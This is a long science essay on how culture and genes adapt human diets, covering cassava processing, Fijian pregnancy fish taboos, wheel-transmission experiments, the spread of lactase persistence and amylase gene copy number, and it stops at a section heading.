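Henrich's best-known example, from *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is the Tukanoan method of grating, washing and resting bitter cassava. If a Tukanoan woman tried a shorter method and stopped once the cassava no longer tasted bitter, she would save time and her family would feel well. The remaining cyanide might harm them years later, but she would have little reason to blame the cassava, and she would hardly ever have seen cyanide poisoning because her neighbours all use the full method. Her own experience would therefore lead her to drop a useful step that she would have kept by faithfully copying her mother.

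Faithful copying explains how a good method survives, but not how it arose. Henrich explains its origin by selection among variants. Suppose some families happen to rest their cassava, others don't, and those who do are slightly healthier. A girl who copies the healthiest women will copy the resting along with everything else they do. She has to notice that they are thriving, but she doesn't have to know why. Over many generations, useful steps can accumulate into a method that nobody could have worked out alone.

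Theorists call such tendencies learning biases. Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people whom others respect, which saves learners from judging success for themselves. Conformist bias is the tendency to copy the majority more often than its size alone would predict. If 70% of cooks rest their cassava, someone who copies a random cook has a 70% chance of learning to rest it, and a conformist has a higher chance. Conformity protects common practices from careless mistakes, but it hinders the spread of a better practice while few people follow it.

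Henrich thinks natural selection shaped these biases. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that people could acquire several of them through ordinary learning from rewards. Henrich's argument could hold under either explanation, although people who rely on rewards may struggle to learn whom to copy when the rewards take decades to arrive.

### Fish taboos in Fiji

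In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) looked for these processes in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people get most of their protein from reef fish. Some of the fish contain ciguatera toxins, which build up in large predators. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had suffered fish poisoning at least once, with acute symptoms lasting about a week. The toxins can also harm a foetus and reach a baby through breast milk.

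The researchers asked mothers which of 17 foods were taboo. Over 87% said that pregnant women must not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle, the five foods the researchers had classed as toxic. Villagers regularly eat all five at other times and prize turtle and moray. Fewer than 5% reported a taboo on staples such as yams and cassava. Most women dropped the taboo on turtle while breastfeeding, when they need more food.

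To find out whether the taboos worked, Henrich and Henrich asked 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and any fish poisoning they had suffered. The women's yearly risk of poisoning was 7.0% in ordinary adult life, 4.8% in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy (about 30% lower) and 2.7% during breastfeeding (about 60% lower). The researchers looked at later pregnancy separately because many women find the smell of all fish disgusting in the first three months.

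Nearly all the women kept the taboos, so Henrich and Henrich could not compare them with women who didn't. They accept that something else may have lowered the risk, though women reported craving fish while breastfeeding. The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. Even if the taboos explain the whole difference in risk, they prevented only about one poisoning for every four women over those years, which is too small a benefit for any woman to detect from her own experience.

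But the danger is much easier to recognise than that of a little cyanide. Fish poisoning follows a meal, and the villagers have a name for it. Someone who knows that moray eel sometimes makes people ill might sensibly keep it from a pregnant woman without blindly following tradition, though the harm to the baby would be much harder to discover.

The researchers also asked 44 women how they had learned the taboos. Most named a mother, grandmother or mother-in-law. Almost a third named elders outside the close family, and almost a quarter named "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine, birth and child care. Fewer than 5% mentioned their own experience. When people in two villages named the wise women, one woman received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as anyone else. Women received more nominations if they were older or had a reputation for knowing medicinal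 plants.

Henrich and Henrich propose that girls learn from their families with little effort, then revise what they know if a respected woman does something different and does better. If everyone copied only their parents, small errors would build up over the generations, though a few people who learn from the most successful can correct them. The interviews fit this account, but nearly everyone already shared the taboos, so the researchers could not watch respected women spread a better version.

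Some women also avoided safe foods. About a fifth reported a taboo on meat from land animals, almost always pork, and some avoided freshwater eels, which villagers think of as similar to morays. The women who avoided freshwater eels agreed less often with the usual answers about other foods (87% against 93%). Henrich and Henrich suspect that these women received unclear advice about freshwater eels and extended the moray taboo to them.

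### Cassava bread and taste

Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin accept that culture preserves techniques that one person would struggle to invent, but they doubt that people copy them blindly. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, they reply to Henrich by dividing cassava processing into two parts. The laborious early steps make cassava less bitter and stop it from causing immediate sickness, so their value is obvious. The later resting step removes the last of the cyanide, but it takes time rather than effort.

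Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich had used, whether letting cassava rest changed the bread. Dufour replied that it gave the bread a more sourdough-like taste and a better texture, which Tukanoans prefer, and that people often commented on how well a woman made her bread. A cook therefore has an ordinary reason to let her cassava rest, and she removes cyanide as a side effect. Maize cooks may have kept using lime for a similar reason.

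This reply explains why cooks might keep the resting step, but not where their preference came from. Mercier and Morin acknowledge that Tukanoans may have rested their cassava out of conformity and then grown to like the result. They propose having people from various cultures taste bread made with and without the resting step. If outsiders also preferred the rested bread, taste could have kept the practice going from the start. If only Tukanoans preferred it, Henrich's explanation would be more plausible.

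A reader's comment on the essay quotes the doctor Hans Rosling, who investigated the paralysis epidemic in Mozambique in 1981. Rosling wrote that everyone there had always known that cassava needed three days of processing, so nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. That year, farmers sold their processed cassava for high prices, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields. Mercier answered that the symptoms seemed acute, so people could plausibly recognise their cause. But the disease was konzo, which follows a long period of poor diet. Rosling's account supports Henrich, because people had kept a rule without seeing the disease it prevented. It also shows a weakness of such rules, since people who have never seen the harm may not realise how much they risk by breaking them.

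### The wheel experiments

Maxime Derex and colleagues in Lille tested whether a technology could improve without anyone understanding it better. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five tries and passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last try rose from 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. The students also judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The fifth student did no better at this than the first, with both averaging about 4.5 correct answers.

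Morin told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is still understanding (*Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*). The students did not move the weights at random, and they avoided changes that would have reduced both acceleration and speed.

Other researchers then challenged the finding that understanding did not improve. A team in Lyon rebuilt the wheel and wrote a longer test. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that understanding rose along with performance. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the task with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Scores on the Lille test again had no clear relationship with speed, but participants who wrote better theories of the wheel tended to build faster wheels, and the theories improved over the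 first four generations.

Högberg and colleagues call the Lille test flawed because participants had to compare wheels after practising only building them. The criticism is reasonable, but their own result doesn't show that better theories produced faster wheels. Later participants inherited both good settings and a written theory from the person before them, and either could have improved the theory they then wrote.

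*The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology* (Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, 2026) reports two experiments, with 900 people in total, that avoided this problem by controlling whether there was anything to understand. Some participants adjusted a simulated wheel. Others moved four sliders that produced the same payments as the wheel, but their instructions did not mention a wheel. For a third group, the computer assigned payments to the slider settings at random, so there was no pattern to learn.

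Payments rose over the generations even in the random version, because people kept their lucky finds and passed them on. Participants who had a pattern to learn earned about 11 pence more per try in the first experiment and about 4 pence more in the second, out of a possible 40. In the second experiment, most of this advantage came in the first three generations. Knowing that the task involved a wheel didn't help. Saral and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not necessary for improvement but can speed it up, especially early. This is the most convincing answer so far because it doesn't depend on a disputed test of understanding.

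### Hadza bows

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied the bows that the Hadza of Tanzania depend on for food. They interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five Hadza camps, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). They asked how small changes to a bow would affect its noise or the speed of its arrows, such as whether an arrow would fly faster if the string sat further from the bow.

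Hadza bow makers understood some of the trade-offs in bow design but not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Custom seemed to determine some design choices, even where a different choice might have improved performance. The Hadza still get most of their meat with these bows, so people can maintain an excellent technology that they only partly understand. The interviews can't show how much the bows' inventors understood. Harris thinks that causal knowledge and cultural accumulation both matter.

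Bows and wheels are much easier to improve than a diet in one respect, because people can see how well they work. A hunter can see that a bow shoots well even if he doesn't know why, and the students in Lille learned their wheel's speed after every try. These studies are therefore good evidence that people can improve something without knowing how it works, but little evidence that they can do so when they can't see the results.

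### When copying preserves mistakes

Copying can preserve a wrong theory even when people see the results of their choices immediately. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, gave the wheel task to 200 people, most of whom first received a theory of how the wheel worked. One theory was misleading because it ignored both of the factors that affect the wheel's speed. After five tries with exact feedback, 30% of the people who had received this theory gave it as their own, while nobody who had started without a theory did. They had tried about as many settings as other people, but mostly ones that fitted the theory, so they saw little evidence against it. Copying also preserved the correct theory, which 45% of its recipients repeated and nobody discovered alone.

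Derex and colleagues also describe a design mistake in early aircraft engines. Designers had attached the turbine blades too close to the part that hot gas flowed over, so heat spread into the disc that held the blades. Engineers knew the disc was overheating, but they did not question the layout they had inherited. Instead, they made the disc from a special steel that was heavy, expensive and less reliable. They took almost a decade to find the simple solution, which was to move the attachment further from the heat.

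Some bad ideas also last because they look right. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients. The nutrients' colours made no difference to the plants, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, the cheapest kind. When all the plants were grey, scores rose over four generations. When the plants were coloured, many people matched the nutrients to the plants' colours, at about five times the cost of the best solution, and scores did not rise significantly. Most people chose to learn from the highest scorer available, but this helped little when the high scorers were also matching colours.

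### Why delayed harm is hard to correct

In an earlier version of the plant experiment, people couldn't see one another's scores when they chose whom to copy, and scores did not rise significantly even when the plants were grey. People can copy selectively only if they can see some sign of who is doing better, and a harm that acts slowly gives a very weak sign.

Suppose that a way of preparing food raises the share of people who eventually become ill from 10% to 15%. A learner compares two older people, one who uses the method and one who does not. In 78% of such comparisons, both are ill or both are well, so the learner learns nothing. In 13.5%, only the user is ill, which correctly suggests that the method is harmful. In the other 8.5%, only the non-user is ill, which suggests the opposite. But if the method made 90% of its users ill within a day, and 10% of other people were ill anyway,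 the learner would reach the right conclusion 81% of the time and the wrong one only 1%.

Selective copying could still eliminate the slower harm, because right answers slightly outnumber wrong ones, but it would probably take many generations. Delayed harm is even harder to eliminate. If the illness begins at sixty, people who use the method will look healthy, as smokers usually do, while they teach it to their children. Conformist bias would also hold back a safer method while it was rare.

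Traditions can also become less useful when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people can copy a technique successfully while conditions stay the same, but often need to know why it works to adapt it to new conditions. In the fishing game described in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, players in a stable environment mostly told their successors which bait to use, and results improved over six generations. When the environment varied, players passed on more about which fish to aim for, but they often included outdated advice about bait, and results did not improve.

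Culture should therefore correct a harm quickly when people can taste, see or feel it soon after a meal, and slowly when it is delayed and has many possible causes. Industrial diets are hard for traditions to adapt to because much of their harm is delayed and the diets keep changing.

Deliberate research can be much faster than tradition, as Goldberger's work on pellagra showed. Modern researchers can follow thousands of people and detect differences in risk that no cook could notice. For diseases such as diabetes, Laland and Brown's argument therefore depends mainly on research and on whether people act on it, much less on the gradual accumulation that Henrich describes.

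## Milk drinking and adult lactase

Fresh milk gives many adults cramps, wind and diarrhoea within hours, so they can connect the harm to its cause much more easily than with cassava or maize. Early herders could also reduce the harm by turning milk into yoghurt or cheese, which removes much of its sugar. Natural selection nevertheless spread the ability to digest fresh milk through much of Europe and parts of Africa and Asia. Few human traits that depend on a single gene have undergone such strong selection in the past 10,000 years, and researchers still disagree about why.

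### Lactose and lactase

Lactose is the main sugar in milk. Human milk contains about 7 grams per 100 millilitres and cow's milk 4.6 to 5.0 grams, according to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* (2023). The body can't absorb lactose whole, so babies make lactase, an enzyme in the lining of the small intestine that splits lactose into two simpler sugars, glucose and galactose. In most people lactase production falls sharply after infancy. Undigested lactose then passes into the colon, where it draws in water and bacteria ferment it. Most adults with little lactase can still drink modest amounts of milk without symptoms.

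People with lactase persistence continue to make lactase as adults. The variants responsible lie inside a neighbouring gene, *MCM6*, and keep the lactase gene, *LCT*, switched on without changing the enzyme itself. The main variant in Europe and much of Asia changes a single DNA letter from C to T, and one copy is enough to keep lactase production going.

Herding peoples in Africa and the Middle East have other variants with the same effect, and *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2025) lists four of them. The European variant and one of the African ones arose independently, and both show strong signs of selection. Different mutations with the same effect are unlikely to have spread among separate herding peoples by chance, and milk almost certainly contributed to their spread.

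### The classic account

In the classic account, dairying came first. Once people kept cattle, sheep and goats, adults with the variant could digest milk, which gave them an extra source of calories, calcium and fluid. They left more children, so the variant spread. As more people could drink milk, they relied on it more, which strengthened selection. This is the standard example of gene-culture coevolution, in which a cultural practice alters selection on genes and the genetic change may in turn affect the practice.

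If this account is right, dairying should have begun before the variant spread, and selection should have been strongest where people used the most milk. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the first prediction but found no support for the second.

### Milk fat in ancient pots

Unglazed pots absorb fat from food. Cattle, sheep and goats make milk fat and body fat in different ways, so one of the fatty acids in their milk contains slightly less of the heavy isotope carbon-13. Chemists can use this difference to tell whether an ancient pot held milk or meat. Evershed and colleagues assembled results, about 30% of them new, from 13,181 pieces of pottery. They found usable animal fat in 6,899 pieces from 554 sites, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500.

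Europeans used milk widely from the beginning of farming, but much more in some regions than in others. Early farmers in the Balkans used a lot, while their neighbours in Greece left almost no trace of it in their pots. The first farmers in Britain used milk heavily, but its use there gradually declined. In central Europe, where an earlier study had placed the beginning of selection for lactase persistence, milk fat was consistently less common than in the south-east, west or north.

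The variant became common much later. Evershed and colleagues examined DNA from 1,786 ancient people in Europe and Asia. The earliest carrier they accepted lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, but the variant reached appreciable frequencies only by about 2000 BC. They discounted two apparent earlier carriers because decay in ancient DNA can turn a C into a T. The mutation may be much older than its first known carrier, since a small sample can miss a rare variant. But Europeans had clearly used milk for thousands of years before many of them could digest it as adults.

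To test the second prediction, Evershed and colleagues built a model in which the strength of selection rose and fell with the share of pots that contained milk fat. They compared it with a model in which selection was constant. Milk use predicted the ancient DNA no better than constant selection did. They also simulated cases in which milk use drove selection. Their method detected the connection in 81% of the simulations that had at least as many copies of the variant as the real data, so it would probably have detected a real effect, though it could have missed one.

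More seriously, pots are a poor guide to how much lactose people consumed. Cheese and butter contain milk fat but little lactose, so a village that made all its milk into cheese could leave the same residues as one that drank it fresh. People may also have kept milk in other containers. Evershed and colleagues accept that the share of pots with milk fat can't show how much of the diet was milk. Their result is good evidence that more dairying didn't simply mean more selection, but much weaker evidence that the amount of fresh milk people drank made no difference.

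### Milk drinkers without the variant

Evershed and colleagues next used the UK Biobank, a database of genetic and health information from about 500,000 British volunteers, to check whether people without the variant avoid milk, as one would expect if it seriously harmed them. Among 20,250 white British participants who lacked the variant, 91.9% mainly used fresh cow's milk, compared with 93.3% of those with two copies. Only 0.63% of all milk users said they followed a lactose-free diet.

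The variant also made almost no difference to health. Participants who had it did not live noticeably longer or have more children, and their vitamin D levels and bone density were no higher. Each copy of the variant was associated with a body mass index only a hundredth of a standard deviation higher. Lactase persistence is very rare in China, yet milk consumption there has risen more than 25-fold over five decades.

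The 91.9% figure comes from a question about which type of milk people mainly use, so it includes people who only add a splash to tea. When the Biobank asked milk drinkers how many glasses they had drunk the day before, people with the variant reported only slightly more than people without it. Few modern Britons get most of their calories from milk, as a hungry herder might have done. The Biobank data show that well-fed people can safely drink the amounts they choose, but they can't show what happens to people who are starving or already ill.

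### Famine and disease

Evershed and colleagues therefore propose that milk was dangerous to people without the variant only in bad conditions. They suggest two ways this could have happened.

The first, called the crisis mechanism, involves famine. Diarrhoea is a nuisance to a healthy adult but can kill someone severely malnourished. People who have run out of other food are also more likely to drink milk without fermenting it first. Selection would then have been weak in most years and very strong in a few. In Mozambique in 1981, hungry families similarly skipped part of the cassava processing that had protected them.

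The chronic mechanism involves infection. Farmers lived in larger, denser settlements, close to animals and with poor sanitation, so they caught more diseases. Someone with an intestinal infection would lose even more fluid by drinking milk they couldn't digest. This selection would have been steadier and would have increased as settlements grew.

No continuous record of famine or infection exists for prehistoric Europe, so Evershed and colleagues used substitutes based on more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates from over 27,000 sites. They used population fluctuations, estimated from the number of dates in each period, as a substitute for famine, and how closely settlements clustered as a substitute for infection. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable if selection varied with population fluctuations than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it varied with settlement density.

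These ratios are less decisive than they sound, partly because each model has one more adjustable number than the constant model, which helps it fit. Allowing for this, chance would produce a ratio of at least 689 about three times in 10,000 if selection had been constant, and a ratio of at least 284 about eight times in 10,000. The results remain statistically significant after a correction for the nine models that the researchers tested. But the comparison relies on only about 30 copies of the variant. It also shows only that the two models fit better than constant selection, so some other explanation might fit better than either.

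The substitutes for direct measures of famine and infection are also weak. A fall in the number of radiocarbon dates could reflect famine, but also emigration, war or an epidemic. Closely spaced settlements might have had more infections, but nobody has measured how many. The models also treat selection as the only cause of changes in the variant's frequency, although migration can change it. Large migrations alter a population's size and its genes, so they could make population fluctuations look like a cause of selection.

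Evershed and colleagues also tested the share of wild animals among the bones at each site, which gave a ratio of 34. This result could support the crisis mechanism, because people may hunt more when their crops fail, or the chronic one, because wild animals carry a greater variety of germs. It therefore does little to establish which mechanism was at work, or whether both were.

### Calories, calcium and clean fluid

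The geneticist David Curtis offers a simpler explanation in *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection* (2023). He points out that most people without lactase persistence can drink milk freely, so avoiding stomach trouble may not be the variant's main benefit. People with the variant also get more energy from the same milk. A litre of cow's milk contains 46 to 50 grams of lactose, which can supply roughly 90 to 200 calories to someone who digests it. Gut bacteria recover some of that energy for people who don't digest lactose, so the variant's advantage is smaller than the full amount.

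Evershed and colleagues found no sign that selection was stronger where people drank more milk, as it should have been if extra calories had mattered all the time. But calories matter most when food is short, so the link with population fluctuations fits Curtis's explanation about as well as the crisis mechanism. The two are hard to distinguish using ancient DNA, because the variant would become more common whether milk killed starving people who didn't carry it, as the crisis mechanism proposes, or saved more of those who did.

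Another old hypothesis is that milk made up for a lack of vitamin D, which the skin makes in sunlight and the body needs to absorb calcium. Le and colleagues (2022), in *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe*, revived it in response to the findings on milk use. They found that selection acted in the same period on the lactase gene, two genes related to vitamin D, and a gene for light skin, which helps the body make the vitamin. They suggest that all these changes helped people get enough calcium.

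Evershed and colleagues' own model gives this idea some support, because a version with stronger selection in places with less sunlight also fitted the ancient DNA better than one with constant selection. But sunlight closely follows latitude, and the variant could have become more common in the north simply because it arose there or migrants carried it there. The Biobank results count only weakly against the hypothesis, because modern Britons have other sources of calcium. The hypothesis can't explain lactase persistence in sunny parts of Africa and the Middle East, where milk may have been more valuable as a fluid with relatively few germs. Selection may well have had different causes in different regions.

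### How long a sweep takes

Whatever the cause, a single rare variant takes a long time to spread. Suppose each copy raises fitness by *s*, so people with two copies have twice the advantage of people with one. If *p* is the frequency of the variant, then ln(p/(1 − p)) rises by about *s* every generation. It is −4.595 when *p* is 1% and zero when *p* is 50%, so the variant takes about 4.595/*s* generations to go from 1% to 50%. If *s* is 1.5%, that is 306 generations, or about 8,600 years at 28 years per generation.

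| Advantage per copy (s) | Generations from 1% to 50% | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 12,900 |
| 1.5% | 306 | 8,600 |
| 3% | 153 | 4,300 |
| 5% | 92 | 2,600 |

The variant spreads most slowly at the beginning because few people have it. With a 1.5% selective advantage, going from 1% to 2% takes 47 generations, or about 1,300 years. Laland and Brown's estimate that a trait can shift by one standard deviation in 25 generations applies to traits that already vary a lot, so it is a poor guide to how fast a population can acquire an ability that almost nobody has.

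The calculation simplifies the biology, because one copy of the lactase variant is enough to digest milk. If one copy and two copies both give a 1.5% advantage, the same rise takes about 372 generations, or 10,400 years.

Evershed and colleagues estimate selection of 1.1 to 1.7% per generation for all their regions combined. If the variant had been at 1% in 4700 BC and selection had stayed at 1.5%, it would now be at about 27%. That is close to its present frequency in Mediterranean Europe (26%) but far below that in the British Isles (75%). Selection in Britain must have been stronger, or migrants must have brought the variant there when it was already fairly common. The estimate for Britain alone, 1 to 6.3%, is too wide to show which explanation is right.

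Later studies also find strong selection. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (Irving-Pease et al., 2024) estimates *s* at 1.94% and finds that the variant began to rise in frequency about 6,000 years ago, before herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas spread into Europe. However, most of the other selected variants in the same stretch of DNA began to rise even earlier. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so some of the lactase variant's rise may have come from selection on a neighbour unrelated to milk.

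Akbari, Perry and colleagues scanned DNA from 15,836 ancient people in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026) and put the probability of selection at the lactase gene above 99%. Apart from a group of immune genes, all the genes that pass this threshold have estimates of *s* between 0.43% and 4.3%. These estimates are for the advantage of two copies rather than one, so they must be halved to compare them with those of Evershed and colleagues. The halved range, about 0.2% to 2.2%, is consistent with an *s* of 1.5% for lactase persistence.

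Akbari and colleagues used modern genomes to fill in missing stretches of ancient DNA. According to *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia* (2026), this method can be unreliable for the lactase variant, because some ancient people carried the DNA that usually surrounds the variant without carrying the variant itself. Such errors could make the variant look more common in early populations than it was, and so make its later rise look too slow. Evershed and colleagues avoided the problem by using only DNA read directly at the variant's position.

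### Yoghurt, cheese and Central Asian herders

Culture offered a much faster solution than genetic change. Bacteria consume part of the lactose when milk ferments into yoghurt, and much of the lactose drains away with the whey when people make cheese, so people without the variant can eat more of the fat and protein in milk. Herders almost certainly discovered fermentation, because raw milk sours in warm weather, and anyone who digested milk poorly could feel the benefit the same day.

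Direct evidence of early fermentation is harder to find than evidence of milk. The website In Touch with Science (2026), in *Fermented milk may have been an offering in 5,000-year-old tombs*, describes how Lone Claudi-Hansen and Adam Cordes studied 330 pots from Denmark. Of the 31 with signs of corrosion, 29 came from inside burial chambers. When the researchers left raw milk to ferment in a replica pot for ten weeks, it caused similar pits and flaking. Mourners may have left something like yoghurt or kefir with the dead, but they could also have left fresh milk that soured in the tomb, so the marks don't prove that people of the time ate fermented milk.

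Present-day herders provide better evidence that people can depend on dairy without the genetic change. *Precision nutrition across climates* (2025) notes that Central Asian herders eat a lot of dairy but generally lack lactase persistence. The European variant has a frequency of 8.9% in the modern Central Asian populations that Evershed and colleagues include. If people there mate at random, only about 17% have at least one copy. Mongolian herders turn much of their milk into yoghurt, dried curds and airag, a sour, slightly alcoholic drink made from mare's milk.

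Laland and Brown would expect this, since a good cultural repair (their Route 1) weakens selection for a genetic one (Route 2). But Europeans were also making cheese at least 7,000 years ago, and lactase persistence still spread among them. It is also unclear whether selection was weaker in Central Asia. Evershed and colleagues estimate its strength there at 0.4 to 1.8%, which largely overlaps with the 0.7 to 2.1% for Mediterranean Europe. The variant may have arrived later in Central Asia or started from a lower frequency.

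If the crisis mechanism is right, fermentation protected Europeans in ordinary years but failed in famines, when people drank whatever milk they had. A cultural adaptation can therefore work well almost all the time and still allow strong genetic selection. The genetic change was more dependable because people with the variant can digest fresh milk when there is no time to ferment it. But the variant took thousands of years to spread, and during that time most people who lived on dairy lacked it.

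## Starch-digestion genes and the speed of genetic change since farming

The lactase variant took thousands of years to spread, partly because it started out so rare. Selection for starch digestion had an easier start because many people already carried extra copies of *AMY1* long before farming. This gene codes for salivary amylase, an enzyme that begins to digest starch in the mouth. When cereals and potatoes became staples, selection could act on these existing differences in copy number.

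### Extra copies of one gene

People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, but a single chromosome can carry several copies of *AMY1* side by side. *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus* (Bolognini, Halgren and colleagues, 2024) reports 2 to 20 copies per person across 147 populations. Other great apes have only one copy on each chromosome.

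People with more copies of *AMY1* generally have more amylase in their saliva, an enzyme that cuts the long chains of sugar in starch into shorter pieces. But copy number is only a rough guide to the enzyme's activity, because stress, caffeine, smoking and the time of day also affect it, as Devarakonda, Hanlon and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of salivary amylase gene copy number on metabolic health*. Salivary amylase keeps working in the stomach, where the swallowed food partly protects it from acid. The pancreas then adds its own amylase, made by different genes, which digests most of the starch in the intestine. Someone with few copies of *AMY1* can therefore still digest starch, so the benefit of extra copies is less obvious than that of lactase persistence.

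The number of copies also changes unusually often. Neighbouring copies are nearly identical, so a cell can line them up wrongly when it makes eggs or sperm, which adds or deletes copies. Bolognini and colleagues estimate that this happens about once every 4,800 times a parent passes on the chromosome. That is roughly 10,000 times the rate at which a typical DNA letter mutates.

### From foragers to farmers

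In 2007, George Perry and colleagues compared seven populations and found more copies of *AMY1* in those with starchy diets. This suggested that people had adapted to starch but didn't show when. *Selective sweep on human amylase genes postdates the split with Neanderthals*, which examined 480 genomes, found signs of selection early in the human lineage, long before farming. More recent selection was hard to find because the usual tests detect a variant that spreads together with the DNA around it. Extra copies of *AMY1* have arisen many times on different stretches of DNA, so they don't leave that pattern.

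Geneticists made progress once they could read pieces of DNA long enough to span the whole group of amylase gene copies. Bolognini and colleagues found that all the modern human versions they examined descend from a chromosome with three copies that existed about 279,000 years ago, so the first duplication must be older than that. Yilmaz, Karageorgiou and colleagues, in *Reconstruction of the human amylase locus reveals ancient duplications seeding modern-day variation*, date it to about 800,000 years ago. They also report extra copies in some Neanderthals, whereas Bolognini and colleagues found none in the three they checked. The New York Times (2024) mentions cooking as a possible cause of the early increase. This is possible, since the earliest direct evidence of cooking is about 780,000 years old, but the date of the duplication is too uncertain to test the idea.

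The later increase is much better documented. Bolognini and colleagues estimated *AMY1* copy numbers in 533 ancient people from Europe and western Asia, and found that the average rose by about 2.9 copies per person over 12,000 years. In the 288 genomes with the clearest results, the share of chromosomes with extra amylase genes rose from about 12% to 86%. Three methods of estimating selection gave an average advantage of 1.75 to 2.7%. One, which allowed selection to vary over time, gave an advantage of nearly 6% between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago and close to zero recently.

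Yilmaz and colleagues instead found an increase among European farmers over the past 4,000 years. The two results are compatible because Yilmaz and colleagues tracked chromosomes with more than three copies of *AMY1*, while Bolognini and colleagues also counted those with exactly three. Selection may have first replaced single-copy chromosomes with three-copy ones, then favoured even higher copy numbers.

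Starting at a frequency of 12% saved a lot of time. With a steady 1% advantage per copy, a variant takes about 200 generations, or 5,600 years, to rise from 12% to 50%, compared with 12,900 years from 1%.

### Potatoes in the Andes

The highest *AMY1* copy numbers found so far come from Peru. In *Rapid adaptive increase of amylase gene copy number in Indigenous Andeans*, Scheer, Landau and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,723 people from 85 populations, including 81 Quechua speakers of Andean ancestry (KSL, *Study shows how a potato-based diet changed the genetics of Andean people*). The Quechua speakers had a median of 10 copies, compared with 7 worldwide (both figures from ScienceAlert), and about 60% of them had 10 or more.

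Scheer and colleagues found that selection had favoured a type of chromosome with at least five copies of the gene, so a person who inherits it from both parents has at least ten. They estimate its selection coefficient at 0.0124 and date its expansion to around 10,000 years ago, about when people in the region began to domesticate the potato. With a 1.24% advantage, a group would leave about 1,012 surviving children for every 1,000 left by an equally large group without it. That difference is too small for anyone to notice, but if each chromosome of this type gave that advantage for 10,000 years, or 357 generations, the ratio of this type to the others would grow about eightyfold.

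The main alternative explanation was the collapse of the Indigenous population after European contact, when disease, famine and violence killed a large share of the people. Chance can change which variants survive such a collapse, so the survivors might just have happened to carry more copies. The researchers tested this by dating the increase, using new comparison data and ultra-long DNA sequencing, which can read through many repeated copies at once. The University at Buffalo (2026) reports that high copy numbers became more common several thousand years before Europeans arrived, and that the signal of selection is also much older than the collapse.

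The researchers also compare the Andeans with the Maya, who share much of their evolutionary history but had no tradition of potato farming, and average six copies. This comparison is weaker evidence than the dates, because two populations can easily diverge by chance.

The case for the potato in particular is less secure. People domesticated it between 10,000 and 6,000 years ago, so selection may have begun before it was a staple. Nature Asia's *Genetics* (2026) names quinoa as another starchy crop that Andean farmers adopted in the same period. Archaeology's *Genetic Study Offers Clues to Survival in the Peruvian Andes* (2026) reports that the Akimel O'odham of southern Arizona and northern Mexico, who live far from the Andes, also had one of the highest averages. The sample included too few of them to test for selection.

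High copy numbers don't require farming either. In *High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories and prehistoric starch-related genetic variation*, Ishiya, Mizuno and colleagues (2026) found about nine copies in a woman from a foraging people who lived in Japan some 8,200 years ago, thousands of years before rice farming arrived. The site where archaeologists found her contained many plant remains, such as walnuts, chestnuts or acorns. A man from the later rice-farming period had about ten copies. Two people can't establish the average for either period, since copy number varies so much between individuals. But the Hadza, who forage for starchy tubers, also have high copy numbers, according to *Unlocking Ethiopia's genomic landscape and its global significance*. The relevant environment is probably a starchy diet, whether people farm the starch or forage for it.

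### An advantage nobody has identified

It is still unclear how extra copies helped people survive or have children. In a Reuters article, Luane Landau, one of the study's lead authors, calls better processing of starchy food "one hypothesis".

There is some evidence that extra copies speed up starch digestion. In one experiment that Devarakonda and colleagues review, people with more copies had a larger rise in blood sugar after eating six starchy foods, but not after canned fruit or table sugar, as expected if salivary amylase were responsible. However, other small experiments found no effect or the opposite one, and digesting starch faster doesn't necessarily mean getting more energy from it. Devarakonda and colleagues conclude that high copy numbers protect against insulin resistance, an early step towards diabetes, though individual studies conflict on this too.

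Early reports that people with more copies were thinner have not replicated well. A study of 6,290 people found such a link, but a later one of 4,464 did not. *Human and bacterial genetic variation shape oral microbiomes and health* (Kamitaki, Handsaker and colleagues, 2026) found no relationship with body mass index among 418,150 British volunteers or 219,879 Americans. These samples are large enough to rule out any important effect on weight in modern conditions but, as with milk, they can't show what happened to hungry people thousands of years ago.

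Kamitaki and colleagues found that each extra copy of *AMY1* raised the odds of wearing dentures by 2.1%, probably because amylase changes which bacteria live in the mouth. They suggest that the gene may have been under selection through oral health, since tooth infections often killed people before modern dentistry. But tooth loss would have selected against extra copies, so it can't easily explain why they spread. It looks more like a harmful side effect of the adaptation that some other benefit had to outweigh.

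### Selection across the whole genome

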